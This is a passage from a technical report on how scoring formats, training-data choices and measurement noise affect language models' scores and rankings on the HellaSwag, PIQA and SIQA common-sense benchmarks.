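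| Mistral 7B | 83.0 | 71.5 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 63.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 65.6 | 78.9 |

Falcon and the original OLMo score close to chance on most of the tests when they have to answer with a letter, although their log-likelihood scores are evidence of considerable knowledge. Models that can answer with letters usually score higher on SIQA and lower on HellaSwag in this format than with log-likelihood scoring. Gu and colleagues link the lower HellaSwag scores to the test's similarity to the models' training task.

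The scoring format can change whether a developer concludes that a model has improved. Between the original OLMo and the April 2024 version, the SIQA score fell by 1.6 points with log-likelihood scoring but rose by 41 points with letters. The format also changes how models rank on SIQA. Falcon beats the newer OLMo by 5 points with log-likelihood scoring but loses to it by 42 with letters.

Two models can also change rank order on HellaSwag alone. When Chizhov and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring, OLMo 2 32B beat Qwen 2.5 32B by 87% to 84%. When they listed the endings and asked each model to answer with a number, Qwen won by 92% to 86%. With about 10,000 items, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The models, items and answer keys were the same, so a change of format is enough to produce a reversal that people might otherwise attribute to different kinds of common sense.

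### What the OLMES standard prescribes

Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, because developers were publishing scores from different procedures under the same test name. It covers ten tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA. For each test, it fixes the prompt and five solved examples, which the team picked by hand so that the correct answer letters were reasonably balanced. It uses 1,000 randomly chosen validation items from each of these three tests.

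For log-likelihood scoring, OLMES prescribes the mean log-likelihood per character on all three tests. This method was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for 13 of them on SIQA. On PIQA, it and the mean per token were each best for seven models. It also takes less computation than the gain, which requires a second calculation without the question, and a widely used testing program already includes it.

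The prompts differ slightly. SIQA items begin with "Question:" and PIQA items with "Goal:", and both end with "Answer:". HellaSwag items have no labels under log-likelihood scoring, so the model continues the passage. Small changes to these prompts matter little. When the team reworded the PIQA prompt and swapped some of the solved examples, none of the five models' scores varied by more than about two points.

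OLMES runs every test in both formats, answering by letter and log-likelihood scoring, and reports the better score. This is meant to allow comparison of weak models, which can't use letters, with strong ones, whose knowledge log-likelihood scoring underestimates. Letters gave the better score for six of the 15 models on SIQA, one on PIQA and none on HellaSwag. An OLMES table can therefore compare one model's letter score on SIQA with another's log-likelihood score, and part of the difference may just be the ability to answer by letter.

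Scoring by answer letter has since given some models the better HellaSwag score too. It did so for four of the 40 models in a longer list, including Qwen 2.5 72B with 97.5%.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) keeps the rule of reporting the better score for most multiple-choice tests, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) still applies it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead gave each test a fixed format, with letters for PIQA and SIQA and the mean per character for HellaSwag. This makes it easier to compare models on one test but harder to compare HellaSwag scores with SIQA scores, because the two tests also use different formats.

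### Why SIQA's zero-shot scores are low

With log-likelihood scoring, all 15 models scored between 46% and 66% on SIQA, even though they ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Google's 54.9% for Gemma 3 27B falls in the same range, so Google probably used this kind of scoring. The table shows a model's HellaSwag score minus its SIQA score, in percentage points, under different procedures. A negative number means the model scored higher on SIQA.

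| Model | Log-likelihood for both | Letters for SIQA only | Letters for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 25.2 | 4.0 | −26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.2 | 11.6 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.9 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

Using letters for SIQA removes about 40% of the gap for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, 56% for Llama 3 70B and 84% for OLMo. The last column is misleading for the smaller models because much of the change comes from lower HellaSwag scores. Llama 3 70B is the clearest case because it does equally well on HellaSwag in either format. After correction for guessing, its gap shrinks from 38 points to 17 when both tests use letters.

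Fine-tuning also narrows the gap. For the RoBERTa system that Kejriwal and Shen trained separately on each test, the gap was only 6.6 points, or about 13 after correction for guessing. RoBERTa is much smaller and older than Llama 3 70B, so the two are not directly comparable. But a fine-tuned model learns from thousands of items how to rate the options, and no longer depends on how probable their wording is. Li and colleagues note that an 11-billion-parameter model trained on common-sense tests beat Gopher, which is about 25 times its size, by more than 10 points on each of four tests, with the largest leads on SIQA and WinoGrande.

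Log-likelihood scoring may suit SIQA badly because its items don't read like ordinary text. A short answer such as "like attending" after "How would Others feel as a result?" would be unusual in a book or on a website. Of the four tests Li and colleagues used, SIQA's answers were the hardest for Gopher to predict. Solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer follows a question, also helped most on SIQA. With 64 of them, Gopher's SIQA score rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, while its HellaSwag and PIQA scores rose by 1 point or less.

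Competition between wordings is a less convincing explanation. Alex might "mop up", "clean the floor" or "wipe up the mess", and a model has to divide its probability among them. If this were the main problem, scoring by the gain should help, but on SIQA it scored 4.4 points lower than the mean per character. Seeing and comparing the options probably matters more, especially when two of them suit the situation and only one answers the question.

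Gemma 3 27B's rise from 54.9% to 81.2% therefore probably has more than one cause. Google gave the model no solved examples on SIQA, while Ettinger and colleagues based their procedure on OLMES, which gives five. If examples helped Gemma about as much as they helped Gopher, they would account for perhaps 5 of the 26 points, and the letter format would account for most of the rest.

However, letter scores can overstate a model's common sense. The April 2024 OLMo scored almost 6 points higher on SIQA than Llama 3 8B, despite doing worse on HellaSwag and PIQA in either format. This may be because its training text contained more questions of this kind. Olmo 3 certainly trained on such questions, since about 6% of the text in a late stage of its training consisted of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had made from Reddit discussions. A model can learn to handle the format from such practice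 without learning anything about people.

Part of the remaining gap is unrelated to scoring. People also scored 9 to 11 points lower on SIQA than on HellaSwag, about the same as Llama 3 70B's gap when it answers by letter. Doubtful answer keys in SIQA could explain much of both gaps.

### When small models can use letters

Eight of the 15 models in the OLMES comparison scored at or near chance on HellaSwag and SIQA when they had to answer with the letter of a choice. Five of the eight had about 7 billion parameters, so size alone does not give a model the ability to answer by letter. On SIQA in this format, StableLM 2 scored 64.3% with 1.6 billion parameters, and Qwen 2 scored 54.7% with half a billion.

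Gu and colleagues tracked the April 2024 OLMo's scores on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, during training. Its letter score stayed at the guessing rate until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its log-likelihood score. A smaller model may need far more text or a different mixture of text. *OPEN-1B* reports an MMLU letter score of 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

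Developers of small models therefore still rely on log-likelihood scoring. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves letter-format tests out of its main results because all its models scored at chance on them. For some tests it instead reports bits per byte, a steadier measure based on the probability of the right answer.

Requiring answers as letters can make a weak model look as though it has no social knowledge. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares ten models using letter answers for SIQA and log-likelihood scoring for HellaSwag. The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM scored 61.1% on HellaSwag but 34.1% on SIQA, less than a point above guessing. Falcon 7B also scored about 34% on SIQA with letter answers, but it scored 60.1% when Gu and colleagues rated each answer separately. xLSTM may therefore know more about people than its SIQA score suggests.

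## Training text that raises one score more than another

Even with the scoring rule fixed, changing the training text can raise one of the three scores and leave another flat. One reason to expect this is that the web has plenty of practical instructions like those behind HellaSwag's WikiHow items and PIQA's household tasks, but few pages that read like SIQA's short invented situations.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format, using small classifiers trained on labels from one of Meta's Llama models. Tutorials, a format that includes recipes, made up 3.6% of the text. Among the topics, home and hobbies made up 5.9% and social life 4.8%. The web has a good deal of text about relationships, but probably little of it is in SIQA's form.

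### Changing the mix of topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random mixes of topics, and another 512 on random mixes of formats, to find out which pages help with which test. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers to HellaSwag and to MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and used the results to estimate the best mix for each test.

| Type of page | Share of web text (%) | Mix for HellaSwag (%) | Mix for MMLU (%) |
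|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 20.2 | 5.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 1.9 | 16.8 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 2.3 | 26.3 |

The mix for HellaSwag looks much like WikiHow, the benchmark's main source. The team then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens of different mixes. They also tried two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4.

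| Training text | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | SIQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text without a quality filter | 57.5 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 30.3 |
| Mix for HellaSwag | 61.4 | 74.0 | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| Mix for MMLU | 54.1 | 69.9 | 48.3 | 33.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 56.0 | 69.9 | 47.9 | 34.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, mix for both | 62.5 | 73.3 | 49.4 | 34.2 |
| DCLM filter | 59.0 | 70.5 | 50.7 | 33.4 |
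| DCLM filter, mix for both | 63.1 | 74.3 | 49.8 | 33.8 |

The mix designed for HellaSwag also raised PIQA by 2.7 points but hardly changed SIQA. The team tried four versions of this mix, based on topics, formats, both together, and clusters of similar pages. PIQA rose with all four, while SIQA fell with three. Each score comes from one training run and about 1,000 items, so a single difference of a point or two could be chance.

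One of the MMLU mixes, which changed only the topics, removed nearly all the pages about social life and most of those about home and hobbies. SIQA fell by 1.1 points, PIQA by 2.8 and HellaSwag by 4.8. As a share of the margin over guessing, the losses were 7%, 13% and 15%. SIQA lost the least, even with almost no pages about social life. A likely reason is that people appear in text on every subject, so a page's topic is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it about motives and feelings. SIQA's low scores under log-likelihood scoring may also make it insensitive to such changes.

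The FineWeb-Edu filter improved MMLU by 4.0 points but lowered all three common-sense scores. It halved the share of pages about home and hobbies and cut the share about social life to 1.3%. When Wettig and colleagues fixed the mix of topics and formats first and then kept the most educational pages within each group, HellaSwag rose from 56.0% to 62.5% and MMLU stayed the same. The filter had therefore lowered the HellaSwag score mainly by dropping certain kinds of page. Developers often describe such filters as selecting for "quality", but whether they would adopt this one depends on which benchmark they judge it by.

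### Choosing pages that resemble a test

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, went further and selected individual pages for their similarity to a benchmark. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each of the benchmark's practice items, with its right answer, into a list of numbers. It does the same for 10 million web pages, less than 0.1% of the pool.
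2. Each item ranks the pages from most to least similar. A page's score is the best rank that any item gives it, so a close match to one item counts for more than a loose match to many.
3. A fast classifier learns to tell the top 10% of these pages from the rest, then scores the whole pool. The highest-scoring tenth of the text becomes the training text.

The team targeted ten benchmarks one at a time, then all ten together, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens for each.

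| Target | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 82.0 | 28.7 |
| PIQA | 60.5 | 82.6 | 27.0 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 74.1 | 53.0 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 46.3 | 71.4 | 28.1 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 81.3 | 48.9 |

Choosing training text to target HellaSwag gave the second-best PIQA score, and choosing it to target PIQA gave the second-best HellaSwag score. Both choices left MMLU scores close to chance. HellaSwag and PIQA evidently benefit from mostly the same pages.

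HellaSwag scores differed by 15.2 points between the best and worst targets, and PIQA scores differed by 11.2. The HellaSwag difference is as large as the one between Gemma 3 1B and 4B. After correction for guessing, the differences are about 20 points for HellaSwag and 22 for PIQA. The choice of text therefore affected both scores about equally, whereas larger models gain more on HellaSwag than on PIQA.

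In a longer run on 1.4 trillion tokens, filtering the text to target all ten benchmarks raised HellaSwag by 2.6 points and PIQA by 2.5 compared with unfiltered text. The DCLM filter, applied to the same pool, raised MMLU by 8.5 points but changed HellaSwag and PIQA by at most half a point.

Mizrahi and colleagues also estimated that a model trained on unfiltered text would need 3.1 times as much computing to match the targeted one on HellaSwag, and 9.7 times as much on PIQA. They suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. That may be true of PIQA, but its scores also rise slowly with computing, so matching even a small gain by training for longer takes a lot of extra computing.

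SIQA was not among the ten benchmarks, so the experiment leaves open whether pages that resemble SIQA items would raise its score.

### Predicting scores from word counts

A much simpler comparison of training text and test covers all three benchmarks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, counted how often each word in a benchmark appears in a training corpus, ignoring word order. If *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus, their measure is the *unigram cross-entropy*

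*H*(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

A word that appears once per 1,024 words of the corpus counts for 10 bits, and a word that appears once per 4,096 counts for 12. The measure averages these values over the benchmark's words, so a lower average means those words are more common in the corpus.

The team trained models from scratch with the same recipe on C4 (an older web collection), DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has 3.4 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens.

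| Corpus | HellaSwag, bits | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA, bits | PIQA (%) | SIQA, bits | SIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.04 | 49.0 | 11.39 | 76.3 | 11.32 | 42.3 |
| DCLM | 11.06 | 48.5 | 11.49 | 75.9 | 11.16 | 42.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.21 | 46.6 | 11.62 | 75.1 | 11.62 | 42.0 |

On each test, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy gave the highest score, and the corpus with the highest cross-entropy gave the lowest score. Moving from C4 to DCLM slightly lowered HellaSwag and PIQA scores and slightly raised SIQA scores. These differences are within the tests' sampling error, but each test ranked the corpora in the same order in all eight comparisons that Kim and colleagues ran with different model sizes and samples of text. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) also found, with 25 corpora, that differences on HellaSwag tend to be small but consistent. Because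 Kim and colleagues' rankings repeated, a lucky training run is unlikely to explain them. But all eight comparisons used the same test items, so they can't show whether new items would give the same rankings.

In one comparison, cross-entropy correctly predicted the order of the three corpora on all nine tests. Three of the four other similarity measures did so on seven tests, and the fourth on one. However, the nine tests produced only three different orders, so cross-entropy's result is closer to three successful predictions than nine. HellaSwag had the same order as PIQA, while its predecessor, SWAG, had the same order as SIQA, even though HellaSwag and SWAG use the same task. Replacing SWAG's film descriptions with WikiHow articles may have changed which training text helps.

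The measure is much worse at predicting the size of the effect. SIQA's words are on average about 38% more common in DCLM than in FineWeb-Edu, but its score differs by only 0.7 points. HellaSwag's words are about 13% more common in C4 than in FineWeb-Edu, and its score differs by 2.4 points.

The corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also selected documents within a single corpus. They made two selections, each keeping the fifth of the documents whose words best matched a group of tests. One group had seven tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA. The other had SIQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word). The table shows the results for 3.3-billion-parameter models trained on documents from DCLM.

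| Documents selected for | Average of the seven tests (%) | Average of the three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group (random) | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| HellaSwag, PIQA and five others | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| SIQA, BoolQ and LAMBADA | 61.3 | 59.6 |

Selecting documents for SIQA's group raised that group's average a little and lowered the other group's by 1.7 points. The same experiment on FineWeb-Edu gave a similar result. A developer can therefore raise one average and lower the other by choosing different documents from the same collection. The average for SIQA's group is weak evidence about SIQA alone, because the group combines three rather different tests.

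### Copied items, familiar style or knowledge

A corpus could raise a benchmark score because it contains the benchmark's items, resembles them in style, or helps the model learn something they test.

Copying is the easiest of these to check. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million documents from each corpus for runs of 13 words that also appear in a benchmark item.

| Corpus | HellaSwag items with a match (%) | PIQA items with a match (%) | SIQA items with a match (%) |
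|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| DCLM | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

FineWeb-Edu had the most matches for HellaSwag but gave the lowest score, while C4 had the fewest for PIQA but gave the highest. If copying explained the differences between corpora, FineWeb-Edu should have given the highest HellaSwag score and C4 the lowest PIQA score.

The low percentages alone are less reassuring, because a million documents is a small sample of the 630 million in the DCLM pool used for selection. Training data can also contain many of HellaSwag's right endings without containing the benchmark, since those endings come from WikiHow articles. PIQA and SIQA largely avoid this problem because workers wrote the answers.

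Mizrahi and colleagues removed training passages that overlapped with the test items and trained again, which lowered the average over their ten benchmarks by only 0.2 points. Kim and colleagues had raised a smaller model's average by 4.1 points by selecting documents for the group of seven tests. When they removed the overlapping documents and trained again, 3.4 points of this gain remained. Exact copying therefore accounts for little of the gains, but neither check would detect reworded copies.

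Style and knowledge are much harder to separate because the same pages teach both. An article on bathing a dog can teach a model that the dog has to be wet before the soap goes on, and also how such articles usually continue. Word counts can't distinguish the two, since words like "soap" and "hose" are part of both. Wettig and colleagues came closer by changing topics and formats separately. The best mix of topics raised the HellaSwag score by 2.6 points, the best mix of formats by 3.1, and the two together by 3.9, so subject matter doesn't explain the whole gain. But tutorials also contain knowledge of procedures, so the gain from formats isn't purely a gain from style.

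Familiarity with how-to writing can help a model reject HellaSwag's wrong endings, which are machine-written. It should help much less on PIQA, where people wrote both solutions, because training on instructions in general should make both more probable to the model. PIQA gains from practical text are therefore better evidence of knowledge than HellaSwag gains, although a model could still choose the correct solution because its wording is more common.

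For a more direct test, Kim and colleagues propose rewording the benchmark items to see whether the link between vocabulary and scores remains. If C4's lead on HellaSwag disappeared when the same scenes were described in different words, familiar wording would be a more likely cause than knowledge.

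## When the three tests rank models alike and when they do not

HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA mostly rank models in general in the same order. Their rankings agree much less among models of similar size, partly because noise can easily hide small real differences. A new mix of training text can also raise a model's HellaSwag score by several points without changing its SIQA score.

### Agreement across a varied set of models

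Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 open models from six families on HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nine were older Pythia and OPT models without instruction tuning, and the other 14 were instruction-tuned models from 2024. They scored all 23 models by log-likelihood.

Four tests form six pairs, which gave six Spearman correlations to average. Gevers and Daelemans first converted each one with Fisher's transformation,

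*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

because equal steps in a correlation do not mean equal changes in agreement. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 raises *z* by 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.36. The average *z* was 1.565, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.92.

The cleaned and reworded versions of the four tests agreed less with one another, with an average *z* of 0.982, or a correlation of about 0.75. Most of the drop seems to come from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), which reworded every WinoGrande validation item and ranked models rather differently from the original. The revised versions of HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA largely kept the original order. Removing faulty items therefore seems to change models' scores more than their ranking, at least in a set of models as varied as this.

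In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including these three. They measured how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models, using Kendall's coefficient τ. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

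| Tests | Kendall's τ | Model pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and PIQA | 0.84 | 92 |
| HellaSwag and SIQA | 0.70 | 85 |
| PIQA and SIQA | 0.65 | 82.5 |

PIQA and SIQA disagree about which model is better in roughly 320 of the 1,830 pairs formed by the 61 models. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for judging benchmarks, counts values above 0.7 as high agreement and values from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate. By that standard, HellaSwag and PIQA agree closely, while SIQA's agreement with each of them is at or just below 0.7.

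Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's for the same rankings, so 0.84 and 0.92 are not directly comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.92 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.75. The six pairs among the same four tests also average 0.75 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies found about the same amount of agreement using different sets of models.

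Tests seem able to agree without sharing a subject. SIQA's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with that of MathQA, a test of mathematical word problems, which was higher than its correlation with HellaSwag's or PIQA's. PIQA's correlation with HEAD-QA, a test of healthcare questions, was 0.82, almost as high as its 0.84 with HellaSwag and much higher than its correlation with SIQA. A high correlation between two common-sense tests is therefore weak evidence that both measure common sense.

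### One general factor, or mostly size?

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, a single quality might explain most of the scores. Researchers look for such qualities with *factor analysis* and related methods, which approximate a large table of scores using a few hidden variables.

Zhang and colleagues used one of these methods, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation across their 24 benchmarks and the second for 13%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) likewise found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

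In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors that together explained 82% of the variation. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). HellaSwag clearly belonged with comprehension. Its *loading*, which measures how closely a task's scores follow a factor, was 0.88 for comprehension and −0.04 for reasoning. The study did not include PIQA or SIQA.

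Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual measures. A second method, better suited to small samples, also separated HellaSwag from the reasoning tasks. However, comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), and all three factors rose with model size. Because the factors are related, finding three of them contradicts finding one dominant factor less than it seems to. The number of factors researchers find also depends on which tasks and models they include.

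Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have nothing like a parameter count. A similar problem would arise if they tested children aged 5 to 15 on arithmetic and vocabulary. The scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, even if the two skills were barely related among children of the same age.

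Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence its benchmark scores, which also contain some measurement error. When Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. This model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error. The leaderboard results covered subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, so the findings may not carry over to HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA.

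Zhang and colleagues' results fit this argument, because their first component also rose with the amount of computing used in training. The agreement between tests could still reflect a real ability, since larger models may well have more common sense, both physical and social.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

Gevers and Daelemans tested criterion validity by checking whether models that do well on the common-sense tests also do well on other tasks that need common sense. They chose eight such tasks and sorted them into three groups.

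| Task | Group | What it is about | Items | Significant positive correlation with the common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | Social | What a mistaken person believes | 192 | Yes |
| SARC7 | Social | Sarcasm | 100 | For accuracy, less consistently otherwise |
| CEI | Social | Emotions and intentions in context | 31 | No |
| Implicature | Pragmatic | What a sentence implies | 121 | No, some negative |
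| Presupposition | Pragmatic | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | No |
| Indirect Requests | Pragmatic | Requests phrased as something else | 64 | No, some negative |
| TimeDial | Events and objects | Times and durations in dialogue | 60 | No |
| TRIP | Events and objects | Physical changes during a story | 100 | Yes |

The "pragmatic" tasks concern meaning that a speaker implies. Gevers and Daelemans expected these tasks to draw on both social and physical knowledge.

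The three common-sense tests poorly predicted which model would be best for a task. Averaged over the eight tasks, the correlation between the test and task rankings was 0.38 for PIQA, 0.34 for HellaSwag and 0.28 for SIQA. A model's rank on one of these tests differed from its rank on a task by about six places. The average difference would be 7.7 places if the two rankings of the 23 models were unrelated, so knowing the test ranking helped only a little. The three best models on HellaSwag were hardly more likely to be among a task's three best than three models picked at random.

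The tasks themselves may explain some of this weakness. CEI has only 31 items, so a model's score can have a standard error of nine points, and even a perfect measure of the same ability might not correlate strongly with it. But Presupposition has 201 items and still showed no significant correlation. The tasks also differ in format from the benchmarks, but False Beliefs and TRIP resemble ordinary benchmark questions in asking for the option that fits a person's belief or a sequence of physical changes. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that this similarity may explain why these two tasks were the most predictable.

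The researchers then tested whether common-sense scores measure anything beyond general ability. They used tests of grammar, advanced science, and mathematics and logic as controls. They removed the part of each ranking that a model's size, family and control scores could predict, then correlated what was left. Some of the remaining correlations were large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, but none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

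That analysis could easily have missed a real but moderate link. Size, five comparisons between families and the control scores use up much of the information in 23 models. Even without the correction, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant.

A second analysis was more favourable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five of the families and used it to predict the task scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They measured success with

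*R*² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. With only size and the control tests, *R*² was about −0.28 for accuracy on False Beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding common-sense scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.45. Presupposition improved too, to 0.24. Predictions for CEI and sarcasm remained worse than the average.

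The common-sense scores therefore contain some information that size and the controls do not, but it helps with only a few tasks. The evidence is also tentative, because six families allow only six rounds of prediction and the best figures come from choosing among the original tests, the revised ones and both together. The revised tests were not consistently better than the originals. The clearest difference was for WinoGrande, where the original had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs and the reworded version had only 0.35.

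Overall, scores on the three tests correlated more weakly with tasks on the same subject than with tasks on other subjects. If SIQA measured social knowledge specifically, it should have predicted the social tasks better than HellaSwag and PIQA did, and those two should have better predicted tasks about events and objects. The tasks about events and objects came closest to this pattern, though not on every measure. A developer who wants a model that understands people therefore has little reason to choose by SIQA score alone.

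### Models of similar size

Agreement between benchmarks drops when the models are about the same size. Across Zhang and colleagues' 24 benchmarks, Kendall's τ averaged 0.52 for all 61 models, but only 0.19 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.15 for those with 9 to 10 billion. These averages cover many tests besides HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA, and some groups contain as few as five models, so the values are rough.

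Gu and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules includes five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Under log-likelihood scoring, HellaSwag and PIQA rank them in the same order, with Mistral first, followed by Llama 3, the April 2024 OLMo, Falcon and the original OLMo. On SIQA, the April 2024 OLMo drops from third place to last, and the order of the others is unchanged. This reverses two of the ten pairs of models, so SIQA's rank correlation with either of the other tests is 0.6 instead of 1. The April 2024 OLMo trailed Falcon on SIQA by more than sampling error would usually produce.

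Developers often compare models that are more alike than these. To choose a training corpus, they may train a small model on each candidate, keep everything else the same, and pick the corpus whose model scores best. Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different corpora to study how reliable each benchmark is for this purpose.

The paper defines a benchmark's *signal* as the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the 25 models, divided by the average score. Its *noise* is how much one model's score varies near the end of training, measured as the standard deviation over its last saved versions, also divided by the average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. A separate experiment compared 20 training runs that differed in either their random starting values or the order of the training text. The variation between runs was closely related to the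 variation within a single run, which takes much less compute to measure.

They also checked whether small models can predict how larger ones will rank. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the 150-million-parameter models trained on them ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | HellaSwag | PIQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio at 1B, accuracy | 11.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
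| Signal-to-noise ratio at 1B, bits per byte | 14.9 | 8.8 | 48.0 |
| Pairs predicted correctly from 150M, accuracy (%) | 74 | 73 | 55 |
| Pairs predicted correctly from 150M, bits per byte (%) | 95 | 73 | 80 |

Differences on HellaSwag are small but consistent, so it has the best ratio of spread to noise for accuracy. It still can't reliably rank 25 corpora in exact order. If the scores were evenly spaced, neighbouring corpora would be only about half a standard deviation apart on HellaSwag (11.8 / 24) and less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart on PIQA.

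SIQA accuracy in the smaller models is almost useless for choosing between corpora. Its 55% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.10 between the rankings at the two sizes. If SIQA's ranking of training texts changes this much with model size, a developer can learn very little about either test from a disagreement between SIQA and HellaSwag in a small experiment. It looks odd that PIQA predicts better than SIQA despite its lower ratio. But the ratios in the table come from 1-billion-parameter models, and SIQA may be much noisier at 150 million, where models know less.

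SIQA is far more dependable when scored by bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the correct answer's text. This suggests that the small models had learned something relevant that did not yet show in their choices. But the wrong options don't affect the score, so a model can improve by making short everyday phrases more probable in general, including those wrong options. Bits per byte may therefore rank training texts more consistently without ranking them by how much social knowledge models learn from them.

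PIQA did not benefit from the switch, even though its signal-to-noise ratio doubled. When Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the 1-billion-parameter ranking, averaging the scores of several saved versions raised HellaSwag's success rate from 92.4% to 94.0% but slightly lowered PIQA's and SIQA's. Some of the remaining reversals may be real, since a text that suits a very small model may not suit a larger one.

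### How noise can hide agreement

The limited number of items adds another kind of noise. Suppose that SIQA and PIQA agree closely about a group of models, so that the models' true scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.9. True scores here are the ones they would get on an endless supply of similar items. If models score about 50% on SIQA's 1,954 development items, the standard error is

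√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,954) = 1.13 points

PIQA's validation set has 1,838 items, and a score near 80% has a standard error of 0.93 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of *s* on both tests, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the standard errors, the correlation that testers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × *s*² / √((*s*² + *e*₁²)(*s*² + *e*₂²))

The table applies this to groups of models that differ by different amounts.

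| Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Expected observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

Noise hardly matters when the spread is ten points, as in a set that runs from small models to large ones. When the spread is one point, the observed correlation between PIQA and SIQA drops to 0.44, less than half its value at ten points. A researcher who saw this figure might conclude that physical and social common sense are largely separate, although the true correlation in this example is 0.9 at every spread. Replacing PIQA with HellaSwag, which has over 10,000 validation items, would raise the observed correlation only to about 0.55, because SIQA's noise remains.

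The calculation overstates the noise because it treats each model's errors as independent, even though all the models answer the same items. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, every score drops together and the order stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between models can change the ranking. If two models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the variance of the difference between their scores is half as large, and the 0.44 in the first row rises to 0.59.

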